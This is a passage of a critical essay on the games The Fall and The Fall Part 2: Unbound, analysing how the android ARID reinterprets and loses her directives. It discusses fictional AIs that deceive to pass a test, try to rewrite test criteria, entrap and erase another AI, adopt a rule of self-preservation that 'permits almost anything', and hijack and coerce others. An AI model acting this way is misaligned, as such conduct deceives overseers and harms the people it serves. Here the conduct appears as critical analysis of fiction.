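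The overly rigid programming that Destructoid blames explains only part of the Caretaker's behavior, because nobody at Domesticon can have wanted it to evaluate the staff. The Caretaker stretched a category meant for droids to cover anyone who failed to do a job, then applied it rigidly. Swain, in PopMatters, compares the Caretaker, whose higher authority is function, to a feudal peasant who looks up to the king but knows that the king also answers to God.

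The Administrator used to log the employees' breaks, monitor life support and run the tests. The staff used to wipe its memory, but nobody did after they were gone. It learned to talk like a person, though recorded announcements still interrupt it, and it made itself a face out of the company logo. It did this partly out of boredom, but it gives ARID another reason: "The closer we get to them, the more we get treated like them." Swain thinks the Administrator sees humans much as a child sees powerful adults.

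Destructoid places ARID between the Caretaker and the Administrator, with strict obedience on one side and imitation of humans on the other, and says she more or less makes a choice at the end. Swain thinks that only ARID becomes conscious, and that the Administrator is ultimately as much a slave to its protocols as the Caretaker. This undersells the Administrator, which asked whether one pilot was worth the stored robots' lives and, by lostsymmetry's account, had felt regret when the staff died. It never escaped its rules, but within them it thought about others, which ARID rarely does.

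### The last test

The final test requires ARID to submit to a simulated drunken house guest. She can't solve it with a motor or a vacuum tube, because passing depends on her attitude. She has trouble despite her directive to be obedient, because she isn't servile. She would have to pretend to be, and she must not misrepresent reality.

Everything is Scary's *I Had to Fall, To Lose it All* finds a chilling undercurrent of misogyny in the long segment that casts ARID as a servile housemaid. According to the article, her female voice makes the segment more horrifying, though she has almost no other feminine traits, except perhaps her complete devotion to a male pilot.

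The test also works poorly because it catches only rebellious droids that can't lie. A rebellious droid that can lie would pass, just as a truly servile one would.

The Caretaker tells ARID that she can instead change the test criteria from the mainframe's central access panel, in the laboratories below. TV Tropes at one point describes her trip there as a mission to revoke her ban on deception, but its own account of the Caretaker's offer suggests that she is still trying to keep that directive, because changing the test means she won't have to lie.

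The offer is a trap. The Caretaker can't act against the Administrator until the Administrator breaks a rule, and on her journey ARID clears away the obstacles that kept the Administrator's control panel secure. When she arrives, the Caretaker sabotages her power systems and declares that she needs de-purposing immediately. She asks the Administrator to help her get repaired. While she is helpless in the repair chamber, the Caretaker returns, declares the Administrator faulty for assisting her and formats it. This erases its memories and personality, leaving only the cheerful recorded voice, which assures ARID that she is "performing optimally".

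The Caretaker has used the same trick as ARID at the rigged door. It could erase the Administrator only after an infraction, so it set up a situation where a decent machine would commit one. Like the function lock, this safeguard failed because the machine it restrained could create the exception.

### What ends the ban on lying

ARID pursues the Caretaker through the depot and defeats it in a final battle, after which the directive against misrepresenting reality disappears. TV Tropes attributes this change to a speech by the Caretaker rather than the victory. The speech attacks her belief that all her deviations served her core directive, and it upsets her system so badly that she becomes able to lie. In the same wiki's list of puzzle solutions, ARID instead alters her own programming.

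The speech is the most likely cause, because an attack on ARID's picture of herself might make a rule about honesty fail. She loses the directive after the battle, but beating an android is no obvious reason for that. The speech also fits what Warner told Miller and Ronaghan about his interest in minds whose view of the world has been shattered. The idea that ARID reprograms herself is harder to accept, since the Caretaker attacks her when she reaches the controls. It may be a loose way of saying that her own reasoning had worn the rule away.

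If the Caretaker's speech made ARID lose her directives, the Caretaker badly miscalculated. As TV Tropes points out, it spent the whole game trying to stop a rogue machine, then gave her the one ability she needed to pass.

ARID goes back to the drunken guest, feigns submission and passes. She no longer has a directive against deception, so the lie doesn't breach one. It is also easy to justify if she believes her pilot is dying. The guest isn't real, no household will ever receive her, and nobody gets hurt. The household tests she passed honestly, by the letter, involved worse behaviour.

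### The scan

In the medical room, ARID begs the Administrator to scan her pilot. The recorded voice answers, "Oops. I'm sorry. There is no human present within the combat suit." ARID takes off her helmet, and there is nobody underneath.

ARID says, "Nothing... Nothing binds me..." The formatted Administrator summons security droids to take her for recycling, and TV Tropes describes ARID as so desperate that she lets them. As they partly dismantle her, her operating system deletes the two remaining directives, and then she wakes up. In his other essay for PopMatters, Swain likens the last image, her helmet glowing alone in the dark, to a horror film's reminder that the monster isn't dead.

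The empty suit explains the deletion of "must protect active pilot" better than the deletion of the obedience directive. Without a pilot, the protection rule applies to no one, so ARID could keep it without having to do anything. But plenty of people and machines could still give her orders. Perhaps obedience had always meant obedience to the pilot, though the wording never specified this.

ARID shut down the other combat suit's AI once its pilot was dead. Her surrender follows from the same standard, that an AI without a pilot has no purpose.

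### What the empty suit does to her defence

The scan shows that there was no pilot in the suit. ARID therefore never endangered one, and she didn't break the third directive even if it is read as a strict limit. But the emergency exception required a pilot whose life was at risk, so none of the locked functions should have opened, and even the shield in the opening scene protected an empty suit.

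Her confession to the Administrator was also false, since she admitted risking the life of a man who wasn't there. The directive on honesty can reasonably require only that she report what she believes, and a machine with wrong beliefs can do that and still mislead people. If the directive required her statements to be true, she broke it every time she mentioned her pilot.

None of this improves her decision at the rigged door. Whether she was reckless depends on what she had reason to believe when she acted. If a man fires at a bed he thinks someone is sleeping in, and the bed is empty, he is lucky, but his decision was just as bad. ARID meant well, unlike him, but the same principle applies to her.

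ARID had reason to be unsure, because she knew the crash had broken the health monitor. Without it, she couldn't tell from the silence whether the suit held an unconscious man, a dead one or no one. TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Fall (2014)* points out that her failure to notice the empty suit is therefore not a glitch in itself. The wiki's main page for the game suggests that the makers used this to fool players, since the signs that Josephs is dead seem so obvious that players don't ask whether they could mean something stranger.

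The long silence should have made ARID a little less confident that Josephs was alive. Suppose, using invented figures, that just after the crash she gives a 60% chance that he is alive and unconscious, 35% that he is dead and 5% that the suit is empty. Suppose also that a living man would have a 50% chance of groaning or stirring before she reached the medical room. If she detects neither, the "alive" share falls from 60 to 30, and the three shares now total 70. The chance that he is alive is then 30/70, or about 43%, and the chance that the suit is empty is 5/70, or about 7%. She would still have good reason to look for a doctor, but she could not be certain that the suit held a living man.

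She might also have found out sooner that the suit was empty, which she sees only at the end, when she takes off her helmet. Opening it in a cave on an unknown planet could have killed an injured man, so her caution there was sensible. But people had worked in the depot for some twenty years, and the Administrator, which used to monitor the life support, might have known whether the air was still safe. Lifting the helmet would have shown her whether Josephs was there, though not whether he was alive, and that was worth knowing before she burnt out the stored robots.

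TV Tropes suggests that ARID may have ended up at a facility for faulty machines because of early glitches, which would make her a discarded suit from the start. This is a guess, and the depot was a strange place to send a combat suit, since it handled household droids and Domesticon had struck it from its records.

Kill Screen's critic noticed that players hear ARID called faulty so often that they start to believe it, and concluded that she had based her course on "faulty data". This is a good defence of the search for a doctor but a weaker one of the pumps, because ARID knew how little data she had.

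### Consciousness, civil rights and self-deception

Steam's page for the game advertises "a story people still argue about", and critics do disagree about what happens to ARID.

Swain calls self-contradiction the most human trait and thinks that accepting it makes ARID conscious. The last test is a better example than the rigged door, because in the last test she actually needs to lose one directive to serve another. But contradiction is weak evidence of consciousness, because a badly written program can also contain conflicting instructions, and nobody considers such a program conscious.

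The makers' comments support Swain's conclusion better than his argument does. Warner told Carle that a story about "waking up" suits a robot because robots are a perfect icon of unconsciousness. But Allard, the writer and voice director, told GameSkinny that he cast Alison Kumar as ARID because she was incredibly emotional, and then had her push the emotion down. If ARID had feelings under the flat voice all along, the ending reveals a mind that was already there. That would also count against Swain's claim that ARID knows only utility.

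*The Fall* reminded Everything is Scary's critic of "rampancy" in Bungie's older *Marathon* games, where an AI passes through melancholia, anger and jealousy to a stable state close to human. The critic gave the game a score of two and a half out of four stages of rampancy. ARID does take increasingly extreme measures, but she ends the game in despair and in pieces rather than stable.

PCGamesN's reviewer sees the game as a fantasy about overcoming red tape that turns into a game about identity and civil rights. The first thing ARID finds after the crash is a pile of dismembered androids. The best evidence for this reading is the Administrator, which had a personality and lost it for helping someone. It had also shortened ARID's model designation to a name, Arid, and tried to get her to name it in return, but she refused. The request was brave because using a human name in the depot was grounds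 for reprocessing. ARID is a less sympathetic case after what she did to the stored robots, but rights wouldn't be worth much if behavior like hers forfeited them.

Horvath's comparison of ARID with Camus's Clamence seemed too harsh when she confessed, but it is more convincing by the end. Horvath starts from the urge some people feel to jump from a high place. According to the study he describes, the brain senses danger and safety at once, and resolves the conflict by concluding that the person was tempted to jump. He thinks people console themselves this way all the time. ARID has a similar conflict because she must protect her pilot but keeps putting him at risk. She resolves it by counting every risk as protection. Horvath also asks whether she is a kind of android rather than a suit.

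Most of ARID's error came from a broken instrument, and that part was an honest mistake, not self-deception. But she had a motive to believe in her pilot, because by her own standard she was useless without one, and she didn't look under the helmet until the end. If TV Tropes is right that the Caretaker's speech broke through a rationalisation, that also supports Horvath.

### Whether losing rules gives her judgement

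ARID never decided that her directives didn't deserve to be followed. She lost the first after the fight with the Caretaker, and her operating system deleted the others while droids were taking her apart. Patrick Klepek, who reviewed the sequel for VICE, sees the empty suit as a kind of freedom, because with no human inside, nothing can stop ARID from thinking on her own. She does have that freedom, but it doesn't ensure that she will think well, since judgement requires at least being able to tell when a rule deserves to be followed.

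The Administrator, by comparison, showed judgement while its rules were still in place, when it decided that helping ARID was worth an infraction. After the format, it had its original programming but no judgement. Having fewer rules gave ARID more room to use her judgement, but she still had to develop that judgement.

### "Save myself"

*The Fall Part 2: Unbound*, released on 13 February 2018, begins where the first game ends. ARID has lost her body, and a human "User" has infected her with a virus. She makes a new rule for herself: "Save myself." The game's Steam description urges the player to "Do anything. Use anyone."

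The new rule looks a lot like the old one with ARID in the pilot's place. It can also be read as a limit or as an aim, and she treats it as an aim that permits almost anything. Unlike Asimov's law of self-preservation, it has no other law above it.

To trace the virus, ARID takes over three robots through the network. Endless Mode's *The Fall Part 2* calls her a parasite, and Allard used a similar word. One host is a butler that brings tea to the corpses of the family it serves. Another, called One, belongs to a mass-produced series and is obsessed with being unique. The third is a companion robot that wants to make people happy. All three have rules, and ARID has to get them to act outside their programming for her benefit, much as the Caretaker did with the Administrator.

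The companion role is the worst case. According to Steam's content warning, the player in this role coerces a character into an intimate encounter by exploiting his psychological trauma. ARID is now the one coercing, whereas in the first game she had to feign submission to a drunken guest.

Klepek complains that the sequel keeps offering false choices. The player can look for a peaceful solution or do what needs to be done, but ARID's new rule always spoils the peaceful one. He accepts that the rule limits her but objects to the game making the point in the same way so many times. The effect is the same as with the button at the pumps, and repeating it doesn't improve it. The makers probably intended it, because the Steam page includes the line "Do you even have a choice?"

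ARID has a virus in the sequel, so her behavior there doesn't reliably show how she acts without directives. According to TV Tropes, the virus causes something like fear when anything threatens an AI's protocols. The fear narrows the options the AI can see, which is meant to prevent the kind of loophole-hunting ARID did in the first game. Even a sensible person might think of little but survival in that state.

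She comes to regret what she has done to her hosts, and what Colonel Josephs, who appears in this game, plans to do with the virus. In the final act, she shares each robot's perspective with the others. The butler learns to see how its actions affect people, One learns to appreciate others, and the companion learns to take care of its own needs. Klepek thinks the game starts to work well around this point. If ARID gains judgement anywhere, it is more likely here than when she lost her directives, because she is finally considering how things look to somebody else.

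Warner wanted ARID to develop slowly. In TheXboxHub's *Exclusive interview with Over The Moon’s Creative Director, John Warner*, he said that stories about personal development often rush people through the milestones, and that an AI stuck in rigid rules can't become "some sort of enlightened figure" after meeting a few problems. Allard summed up the first game as "deconstruction" and the second as "building a healthy self". On this plan, ARID is only partway through her development when she uses everyone around her, though she has started calling herself Arid, the name the Administrator gave her.

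*Unbound* ends with the three hosts recovering ARID's body and meeting an army of machines ready to fight humanity. Warner told TheXboxHub that the third part would be simpler and, he hoped, much quicker to make. On 10 August 2023, however, Over The Moon announced that it had cancelled the game because of the second part's financial failings, and its website now mentions only the first two. Unless the studio changes its mind, players won't see the rest of ARID's development. Destructoid's reviewer thought the first game's ending could work as either a cliffhanger or a finale. Klepek was disappointed by the sequel but still recommended the original as a complete story.
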